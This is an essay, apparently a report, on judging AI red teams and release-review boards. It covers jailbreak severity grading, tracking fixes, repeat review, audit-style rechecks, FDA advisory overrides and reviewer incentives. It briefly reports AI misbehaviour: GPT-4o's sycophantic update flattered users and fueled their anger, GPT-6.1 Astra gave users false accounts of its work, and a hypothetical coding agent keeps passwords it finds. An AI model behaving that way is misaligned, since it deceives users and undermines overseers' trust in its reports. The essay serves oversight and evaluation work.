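Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so nobody should average the level numbers. Suppose one team reports 20 jailbreaks at CJS-1 and another reports one at CJS-4. If each level is four times as serious as the last, the CJS-4 finding equals 64 CJS-1 findings, and the second team did far better. If each level is only twice as serious, it equals eight, and the first team did better. The draft doesn't give the multiple, so an organization that wants to add up findings has to choose one before it sees the teams' results.

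The scale measures how urgently a company should respond, not how well a red team did. A jailbreak that took months to find scores zero on discoverability while it remains secret and full marks once somebody posts it online, even though finding it was more impressive when nobody else could. An organization judging a red team should look mainly at capability gain and breadth, and give extra credit for flaws that other teams missed.

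Grades also change with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be graded CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw. The organization should therefore record the grade on the day of the report and judge the team by it, but use the current grade to decide what to fix next.

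The company that has to fix a flaw shouldn't be the only one to grade it. For example, Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report leads to a low score under Anthropic's own scale. Comparing findings with what weaker models can do is sensible, but a grader who wants a low score can choose comparisons that produce one, and the rule against lowering the level doesn't stop the grader from setting it low at the start. Two outsiders could grade a sample of findings without seeing the company's grades, and the organization could then compare the two sets of grades.

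Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had since proposed its own rating system. The Forum's founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, in the style of CVSS, the scale that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. A common scale would make it easier to compare red teams at different companies. The CJS draft covers only cybersecurity, so a finding that a model lies about its work or helps with a biological weapon needs a separate scale.

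### Tracking findings until somebody fixes them

A severe finding does no good if it stays in a report. For each one, the organization should record the answers to four questions, with dates:

| Question | What a "no" may mean |
|---|---|
| Could somebody outside the team reproduce it? | The finding was a fluke, or the team kept poor records |
| Did the developers fix it? | They accepted the risk, or nobody took responsibility |
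| Did the fix survive a new attack? | It blocks the reported prompt but not the underlying flaw |
| Did the finding change a decision? | It was minor, it came too late, or somebody ignored it |

Because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary, a flaw that appeared once may not appear again. To make its findings reproducible, a red team should save its exact prompts, the model version and the settings, and report how many attempts succeeded. Shared standards for this are still developing. MLCommons (2026), which builds AI benchmarks, lists attack code that others can audit and rerun among its priorities for future work.

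Suppose a team reports 30 flaws that others can reproduce. The developers say they have fixed 24, but in retesting, a new attack gets past six of the fixes. The company might report that it has dealt with 80% of the flaws, when the correct figure is 60%. The red team shouldn't lose credit for the shortfall, because it reflects the developers' work.

The people who retest a fix should try variations as well as the original attack. For instance, the success of Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier against the jailbreak in Amazon's report doesn't show how well it handles variations. Anthropic says in the rare cases when the reported technique still works, the model's answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong. Their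 assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's own, though success rates for each version would make it more useful.

A fix also has to last. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged on the new one. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. Rerunning an old attack takes little effort, so a company should keep every successful one and try it on each new model. If an old attack still works, the failure belongs to whoever was supposed to fix the problem, not to the red team that found it.

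Outsiders need a way to report flaws and check the repairs. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Anthropic's program for Fable 5 is more open, since researchers can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing, and tell other affected companies. But it doesn't pay them, and it covers only cybersecurity.

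A finding's value doesn't depend only on whether it changed a decision. Amazon's jailbreak got Fable 5 suspended, but it may have given attackers nothing new. A finding can also be useful when the release goes ahead, since it may have led to a safeguard or shown that the remaining risk was small.

Before the red team begins its attack, the people responsible for the release should write down which results would lead them to delay it, which would lead them to add a condition, and how long the team must search before they will treat a lack of findings as reassuring. If no result would change what they do, the company should give the team a different question or more time. Suppose they write that one reproduced jailbreak at CJS-3 will delay the release, and the team finds one, but they release the model on schedule anyway. The red team has then done its part, and the organization should ask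 the decision makers what changed their minds.

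## Judging boards and individual reviewers by repeat review and overruled advice

A red team may report dozens of findings a year, but the board that weighs them may rule on only ten releases. If the board blocks three and the other seven do no serious harm, its record is consistent with any miss rate from zero to about 35%. The organization can still find out whether a second panel would have reached the same verdicts, whether the evidence on file supported them, and what happened when managers ignored the advice.

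### Giving the same file to a second panel

The best-known tests of repeat review come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014, its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent some of the submitted papers to two committees that worked separately. According to their later account, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they chose about 170 of 1,678 papers. The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers and did not tell the reviewers about it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compare the two years:

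| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23% for 2021 slightly understates how often the committees disagreed, because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 27%.

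A disagreement rate means little without the third row. Two boards that each block 5% of models at random will disagree on 9.5% of them, which makes them look consistent. At NeurIPS, the committees avoided only about a third of the disagreement that random decisions would have produced.

Rare verdicts were the least consistent. The two sets of committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special honors and agreed on three. For ethics review, which is more relevant to a safety board, one set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The reviewers probably had different ideas about what deserved a flag. If every flag had instead been justified, the overlap method from the previous section would put the number of papers that deserved one at about 169, and each set of committees would have caught about one in eight. Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers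 were unsure which papers to flag, so an organization that wants consistent safety reviews should first write down what counts as a concern.

**Two boards can agree and both be wrong.** Two boards that approve everything agree every time, and so do two boards that rely on the same misleading summary of the tests. But if the question has a right answer, two panels that give opposite verdicts on the same file can't both be right, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For NeurIPS in 2021, that would be at least 11.5%. The true figure could be much higher, because the disagreement rate leaves out mistakes that both panels make.

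Whether to accept a paper may not have a right answer, though. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in recommendations to subjective opinion. A safety board can remove some of this subjectivity by deciding in advance how bad a hold and a harmful release would each be, so that its members argue only about the probability of harm.

The reasons for a disagreement matter more than the rate. The 2021 chairs asked the committees' senior members about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the members called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had overlooked, such as an incorrect proof. A board doesn't need to remedy a close call, but an overlooked problem shows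 that the first panel didn't look hard enough.

**Repeat review with ten files.** If two panels disagree on two of ten releases, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from 6% to 51%. The organization should therefore compare more than the verdicts. Here is how two panels might assess the same coding agent:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that users lose files | 3% | 4% |
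| Chance of a serious cyberattack | 0.5% | 4% |
| Transcripts read | 300 | 900 |
| Main concern | Careless deletions | The agent keeps passwords it finds |
| Verdict | Release | Hold |

The panels agree about lost files but differ eightfold about cyberattacks, probably because the second panel read transcripts that the first never opened. This comparison provides useful information after a single case.

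Both panels have to finish before the decision, because everyone in the company will know the verdict once the model is on sale. They also need the same information. For 50 duplicated papers at NeurIPS, authors replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher score. A development team might also put more effort into persuading the friendlier panel, so each panel should see every answer the developers give to the other.

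The second panel can also improve the decision. Suppose two panels are each as good as reviewer A in the earlier example and make independent mistakes. If the company held any model that either panel wanted to hold, the hit rate would rise from 70% to 91% and the false-alarm rate from 15% to 28%. The chance that an approved model is dangerous would fall from 3.8% to 1.4%, just below the 1.5% threshold. But if a dangerous model that gets past one panel has a 60% chance of getting past the other, the chance would fall only to 2.7%, and the company should still hold a model that both panels approved. It is therefore better for the second panel to have different training and tools from the first.

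### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

An organization with thousands of cases can learn about its reviewers without reviewing any case twice, if it assigns the cases at random. Every reviewer then gets roughly the same mix, so large differences in their results must come from the reviewers. The New York bail study described earlier used differences between judges in this way.

Imagine that three employees of an AI company decide appeals from users whose accounts its software has suspended for misuse:

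| Reviewer | Appeals | Refused | Users reinstated who then misused the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| F | 10,000 | 2,500 | 200 |
| G | 10,000 | 2,500 | 400 |

F refused 1,500 more appeals than E and prevented about 100 more cases of misuse. If F would have refused everyone that E refused, about 1,400 of the 1,500 extra refusals were needless. The company has learned this without knowingly reinstating anyone it thought dangerous. G also refused 1,500 more appeals than E, but more of the people it reinstated went on to misuse the model. G is therefore both stricter than E and worse at telling users who will misuse the model from those who won't.

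Even without the last column, the company would know that at least one of E and F was making errors. E refuses 10% of appeals and F refuses 25%, so they would disagree on at least 15% of any shared pile, and their average error rate must be at least 7.5%.

Release decisions rarely allow this because a developer makes few of them and often has only one panel. A company with several reviewers would also assign models by expertise, not at random. If two equally strict reviewers each decided ten similar cases, and both tended to block about a third, their totals would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The company can use the method on smaller decisions, such as appeals or requests for special access, if the same people handle those.

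### Rechecking finished reviews

Auditors have a problem much like that of release reviewers, because nobody may ever discover the fraud that a careless audit missed. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) therefore rechecks a selection of finished audits. It asks whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion when they gave it, which it can judge without knowing how things turned out.

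The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the steps. Inspectors choose the audits without input from the audit firm. They read the working papers for selected parts of each audit, usually the riskier ones, and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still suspect one, they put it in writing, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to report it. The most serious category, Part I.A, is for audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct, just as a model may be harmless even if its safety review was poor.

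The PCAOB inspected parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found such deficiencies in 23% of them, down from 38% in 2024, according to Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The results for the six largest firms come from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
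| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The 23% is not an estimate for all American audits, because the PCAOB mainly inspects audits it considers risky. At the firms it inspects every year, 71% of its selections in 2019 were based on risk and only 22% were random, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). An AI company that checks a mixture of risky and random files should report a separate rate for each group. A company with ten decisions a year can avoid the problem by checking all of them.

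CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) considers whether the fall in deficiencies is due to better audits or more lenient inspectors. It puts the probability that EY's improvement was due to chance at one in 6,000. It notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The reports on the four biggest firms all had the same date in 2025, but were spread over nine weeks in 2026. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

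EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The rate for foreign members of the global audit networks rose from 24% to 26%, which is evidence against inspectors having become more lenient with everyone but doesn't rule out leniency toward the big American firms. Audit regulators worldwide found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected, up from 34% in the previous survey, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. So the American improvement doesn't seem to be part of a worldwide trend.

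An organization can test whether its inspection standard has changed by giving this year's inspectors old files with the earlier findings removed. If inspectors found deficiencies in 12 of 30 files in 2024 and this year's inspectors find them in only four of the same 30, the standard has become looser.

**Rechecking a release file.** An inspector from outside the review team can ask similar questions about an AI model:

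| Question | Example of a deficiency |
|---|---|
| Did the tests cover the harms the reviewers named? | The file calls the hacking risk low, but nobody tested for it |
| Do the summaries match the raw results? | The summary mentions no deletions, but the inspector finds three in 200 transcripts |
| Did the reviewers respond to the red team's findings? | The file never mentions a reproduced jailbreak |
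| Does the verdict follow from the estimates? | The panel put the risk at 3%, twice the threshold, and approved the model without giving a reason |

All four questions also apply to blocked models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If the files show that reviewers blocked a model because of one transcript that nobody tried to reproduce, the block was badly supported even if the model was dangerous.

A release file is easier to recheck than an audit in one respect. PCAOB inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the client has published, not the client's books. An AI company's inspectors can rerun a test on the model itself, as long as the company has securely stored the exact version the reviewers saw. They should inspect the file before much is known about how the model behaves in use, or outcome bias will affect their judgment.

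The PCAOB's new leaders plan to look at each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A safety board should hesitate to copy this, because a company can have every kind of test and approval stage and still make a poor decision, which an inspector will only notice by reading the file.

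### When the organization overrules its advisers

The FDA regularly asks committees of outside experts to vote on a drug, but does not have to follow the vote. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared the votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did. The agency usually agreed with its advisers. When it disagreed, it tended to be less willing than they were to approve new products and new uses, but also less willing to make safety changes.

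The FDA disagreed with its advisers most often over safety. RAPS quotes Zhang as saying that the agency departed from the advice after 13 of 27 meetings about safety actions, and that in 12 of the 13 it did less than the committee wanted. The study counted the FDA as disagreeing if it had not acted within a year, so some of the 12 may have been delays rather than refusals. The agency was more cautious than its advisers about new drugs and less cautious about drugs already on sale. In both cases, it tended to leave things as they were. An AI company that has already announced a launch date might instead lean towards launching, since going ahead is then the easier course.

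*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023), a later study, seems to contradict part of this. It examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that the FDA more often approved a drug after a negative vote than turned one down after a positive vote. The two studies cover different years, and Daval and colleagues followed the FDA's actions until November 2022. A drug that the FDA first refused after a positive vote could win approval by then and no longer count as a disagreement. An organization should therefore record both its first and final responses to a piece of advice.

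It should also record the size of the majority. The FDA was more likely to depart from the advice of a divided committee, which is reasonable, since a vote of seven to six gives little guidance. Its approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, after a nearly unanimous vote against, needed a much better explanation.

The organization should also count how often it asks for advice, because if it stops asking on difficult cases, it will have no advice to overrule. According to RAPS, the share of newly approved drugs that the FDA had first referred to a committee fell over a decade.

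Advice that a company overruled can be the best evidence of whether its reviewers are any good. Suppose a company has made 50 release decisions in five years. Its reviewers recommended release 38 times, and the company agreed every time. They recommended a hold 12 times, and in five of those cases the board overruled them and released the model.

| Reviewers' advice | Models released | Caused serious harm |
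|---|---|---|
| Release | 38 | 1 |
| Hold | 5 | 2 |

If the reviewers' warnings were worthless, the chance that two or more of the three harmful models would be among the five they had warned about would be only about 3%. The seven models the company held were probably even more dangerous, because a sensible board overrules the warnings it finds least convincing. For the same reason, even if none of the overruled warnings had come true, that wouldn't prove the reviewers were too strict.

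### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

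The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked useful on their own. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the update generally did well in automated tests. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said after talking to the model that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it.

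OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' unease was enough reason to hold the update. It released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers deserve some credit, but less than hindsight suggests. They noticed that something was wrong but didn't say what it was or how likely it was to do harm. We also don't know how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The testers' unease about this one was a good reason to wait if it was the only one that felt off to them, but it was hardly informative if four of the five did. A company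 can find out how informative its testers' unease is by having them write down after each session how worried they are and what they expect users to complain about.

The decision to launch was a misjudgment, not just bad luck. Sycophantic models are pleasant to use, so a test of whether users liked the model was likely to favor sycophancy, and the automated tests didn't measure it. The favorable numbers were weak evidence against the testers' concern, so OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and built a test for sycophancy. Delaying the update by a week or two would have done little harm, since OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle.

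OpenAI made several changes afterwards:

- It began adding tests for sycophancy to its reviews before launch.
- It said it would treat problems of behavior, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B tests looked good.
- It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them.
- It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

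The second change is the easiest to check. OpenAI can list every launch since May 2025 on which testers raised a concern about behavior, and show how it responded to each. The new policy was meant for cases like the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave users false accounts of its work. But one example doesn't show how OpenAI treats quieter objections to models unknown outside the company.

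The GPT-4o case is unusually well documented, but the account is OpenAI's own, and it leaves out how many testers objected, how strongly they objected, and who overruled them. An organization that wants to assess its own reviewers needs all of this information on file and should collect it from the reviewers before the launch.

### What a board can stop and what it can see

It is unfair to blame a board for a release it had no power to stop, or for a fault nobody let it see. Three arrangements at AI companies differ in the power and access they give reviewers.

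OpenAI said in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and the committee can still halt a release. But the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations, so the people who want to launch a model may also choose what the committee learns about it. The committee's part in the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is not publicly clear.

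An earlier body, the Deployment Safety Board, had members from both OpenAI and Microsoft and was supposed to approve major models before either company deployed them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft at first disputed this. If Kokotajlo was right, the board's biggest weakness was that a company could deploy a model without its approval, and its approval rate for the models it did review would not reflect that.

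Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders see its models. Johnson reports that by November 2026 it had embedded staff from the testing organization METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. They can presumably discover things a committee would never hear in a briefing. However, Johnson doesn't mention any power to delay a release, and Anthropic still decides what to do if they find something alarming.

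An organization can check how much power and access a board really has:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can a release avoid the board? | Compare the board's agenda with a list of everything the company launched, including pilots and internal use |
| Does the board have time to object? | Count the days between receiving each file and the planned launch |
| Can it get its own evidence? | Count the tests and documents it asked for, and how many it got |
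| Does a "no" have any effect? | Follow each objection to the final decision |
| Can the people it restrains get rid of it? | Read the rules on appointment, dismissal and pay |

A board that has never blocked anything may still influence developers, who may fix their models before the meeting because they expect tough questions. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the first version of each proposal with the version the board approved. If the developers added safeguards or dropped the riskiest features in six of ten cases, the board probably has some influence. If they changed nothing in any of the ten, either the proposals were already very good or nobody was afraid of the board. Giving the board a file with a planted flaw would help show which.

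Independence is harder to measure. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and the companies they examine are among their most likely future employers. One person who helped write Ziosi and colleagues' report on California's AI law has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves aren't improper, but a company should record such connections before it treats an outsider's approval as independent evidence. It should also ask embedded evaluators for a written recommendation before each release and let them keep a copy, so that the company doesn't hold the only record of having overruled them.

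## What reviewers do once they are measured

Reviewers who know how their organization judges them tend to do what gets them a good assessment, even when it makes their decisions worse. A reviewer's safest course is to block releases if the organization mostly sees harmful ones, and to approve them if it mostly sees late launches.

### Are drug regulators too cautious?

The best-known claim of this kind is that the FDA has an incentive to delay drugs. Reporters can interview people hurt by a drug the agency approved, but patients who need a good drug that it delayed usually have no idea the drug exists. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, Henry Miller gives the 1976 swine flu vaccine as an example of what officials fear. It prevented influenza but temporarily paralyzed a small number of people, and Miller says one such approval can ruin a career. Drug companies could complain about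 delays, but an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says they seldom do so loudly because they don't want to antagonize the agency or alarm investors.

These critics describe a motive for officials to be too cautious, but having a motive doesn't prove that they are. Officials may also have a motive to hurry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA protects its reputation with several audiences, including patients who want new drugs. In the 1980s, AIDS activists protested at the agency's headquarters. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes an observer who thought that FDA staff "didn't realize they were protecting people to death" until AIDS patients alerted them.

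According to Olson (2002), the average FDA review took about two and a half years between 1980 and 1992. Complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies then led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay fees and the FDA promises faster reviews. Carpenter also found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease had a richer patient organization or more media coverage, after allowing for many clinical differences. Review times did not appear to depend on which party controlled Congress or the presidency.

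Rich patient groups may also pay for research that makes a drug easier to review, so their pressure may not explain the whole gap. Still, the finding suggests that the agency's caution depends partly on who can complain. A patient with a rare disease and no patient group may wait longer for an equally good drug.

When a reviewer at an AI company holds a release, the people who lose are much easier to identify than the victims of drug delay. The sales team knows the launch date, and customers know what they were expecting. The people a bad release would hurt don't know who they are until it happens. So the pressure on reviewers mostly favors approval before a launch and caution after a disaster. A company that has never had a disaster should worry more about leniency than the FDA's critics would suggest.

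### Reviewers who avoid complaints

Fear of complaints can bias even reviewers who want to do a good job. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who decides whether to be tough or generous with an electricity company. The regulator should be tough if the company's costs have fallen and generous if they have risen. The regulator has imperfect evidence about the costs, but an able regulator's evidence is right more often. Future employers can't observe ability, so they infer it from the regulator's mistakes. The company knows its true costs and can recognize those mistakes, but it publicizes them only when the regulator has been too tough.

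Suppose half of all regulators are able and judge correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are right 60% of the time. If everybody follows the evidence, an employer will reason as follows:

| What the employer sees | Chance that the regulator is able |
|---|---|
| A generous decision (nobody learns whether it was right) | 50% |
| A tough decision that was right | 60% |
| A tough decision that was wrong | 20% |

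An able regulator who is tough can expect a reputation of 56% (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%), compared with 50% for being generous. A less able regulator who is tough can expect only 44%. So a less able regulator who cares enough about reputation will sometimes be generous even when the evidence favors toughness. They won't always do this, because employers would then take any tough decision as a sign of ability, and being tough would again be better for their reputation.

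The bias reverses if critics publicize only the mistakes of generous regulators. For release reviewers, a "tough" decision is a hold. If the product team challenges every hold and nobody rechecks approvals, the weaker reviewers will approve too much. Those reviewers will block too much if the press reports every harmful release and nobody examines the holds. In Leaver's model, the bias disappears when both kinds of mistake come to light, or neither does. An organization can recheck the files on holds and approvals equally often, even though it can't find out what every blocked model would have done. This takes skilled inspectors' time, some of it on decisions that nobody has complained about.

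Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate American electricity prices. A company whose costs rise will ask for a price review, but when costs fall, the commission usually has to start the review. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with longer terms worry less about their next job and should therefore start more of these reviews. The rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favor, predicts fewer reviews, since a bribe buys more from someone who will be in office longer.

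The data fit Leaver's prediction. Where companies' operating costs were lowest, a six-year term was associated with a 12-point higher chance of a review in a given year than a five-year term, but where costs were highest, the longer term made no difference. Each additional year was also associated with household electricity prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver estimates that this saves each household around $20 a year, but that assumes a household uses about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the typical American figure. About $7 is more realistic.

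States weren't assigned their term lengths at random. Leaver adjusted for many differences, but states that choose longer terms may also differ in ways nobody measured. The results are stronger evidence against the bribery theory than for the claim that commissioners were avoiding complaints.

A company can give board members fixed terms of several years and dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect, but it may then be stuck with a poor reviewer. If a board decides ten releases a year, a careless member with a six-year term will vote on 60 of them. Short fixed terms may be worse than open-ended appointments, though. After a scandal at its central bank, Italy replaced the governor's open-ended appointment with a fixed term, and Leaver warns that this could make the governor more inclined to avoid complaints.

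### Drug approvals just before the deadline

The 1992 law gave the FDA six months to review a priority drug and 12 months for most others. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, but it gained little by hurrying a drug that was already late.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Earlier drugs show no such peak. For other drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month while that was the deadline, then in the tenth month after Congress changed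 the law. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines.

The claim that hurried approvals are worse is more controversial. In 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline. Their data, described in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), covered new drugs from 1950 to 2004. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter, and the researchers published a correction.

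The 2012 study repeated the comparison for 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. Drugs approved in the last two months before the review deadline had about seven times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as the others, and about three times the odds of a new boxed warning. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA rushed the final stage, when it settles the label warnings and risk management plans. If the same happens at AI companies, hurried reviewers may set the wrong conditions even when they reach the right verdict.

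In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this study also contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After making their own corrections, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Neither side was neutral, since two of the three had signed the FDA's 2008 letter and Carpenter was defending earlier work.

Withdrawals are so rare that a few errors in the data could easily change the result. Suppose the FDA approved 100 of the 337 drugs just before a deadline, and later withdrew six of them and two of the other 237. The odds of withdrawal would be 7.5 times as high for the first group as for the second. If two of the six had the wrong approval date and belonged in the second group, the ratio would fall to 2.5.

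Even perfect data wouldn't settle whether review deadlines cause problems with drugs. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and take until the deadline over the hard ones, which would cause more problems however long the review took. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but nobody can fully adjust for how difficult a case looked to its reviewers.

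*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by comparing drugs according to when they were approved. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, although no official quota requires it. Drugs approved at these times later had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths. The end of a month has nothing to do with how difficult a drug is to review, so this is better evidence that rushing itself causes harm, though it isn't conclusive because reviewers still choose which drugs to finish before the holidays.

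Faster review can leave patients as a whole better off even if hurried approvals are worse on average. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most about 56,000. The estimate of years lost is certainly too high for drugs that were later withdrawn, because it assumes that the law caused every withdrawal and that those drugs helped nobody. But it leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. The estimate of years saved is indirect, because it was made by estimating the economic benefit from drug sales and converting that into years of life, not by counting patients who survived.

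Their estimate covers the whole law, including the money it raised for staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found that every 100 additional FDA staff were associated with reviews 3.3 months shorter, and that the amount of funding mattered much more than its source. A company that wants faster safety reviews can therefore hire more reviewers as well as set a deadline. The benefits of the 1992 law are not a reason to set a deadline without hiring.

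A company can also watch for decisions that pile up just before a launch and check whether the reviewers read fewer transcripts, or left more of the red team's findings unanswered, than they did for other decisions. Tracking this alongside the share of reviews that finish on time makes it harder for reviewers to meet deadlines by cutting corners.

The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief on the study by Cohen and colleagues, describes two further remedies. Regulators could spread approvals evenly over time, or put some approvals from busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second look before they become final. Both would delay some good products. If a second look at an AI model costs $2.5 million in delay and a harmful release costs $2 billion, the second look is worth it when it stops a harmful release more than once in 800 times.

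### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Credit, like blame, can distort behavior, because people notice a rescue more easily than a disaster that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties over five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties that received more disaster relief, but on average it gained none for spending on preparedness, such as flood protection.

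Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

The $15 is a rough estimate, with a statistical margin of error that runs from about $3 to $27. It is also an average for past projects, and the next project might achieve less if the government had already chosen the best ones. The finding about votes comes from comparing each county with itself at different elections, which removes lasting differences between counties but doesn't explain why voters gave no credit.

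Voters may not have known that there was any prevention to reward. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, used two national surveys to ask Americans what they wanted. A large majority wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programs, and preferred prevention to relief. They also favored hypothetical candidates who supported it. Ballot measures to pay for prevention passed as often as other measures, so the support was not limited to survey answers. Gilens and colleagues suggest that relief gets more credit because it happens while the media are covering the disaster. Voters who rewarded relief in actual elections might therefore have rewarded prevention too if they had heard about it.

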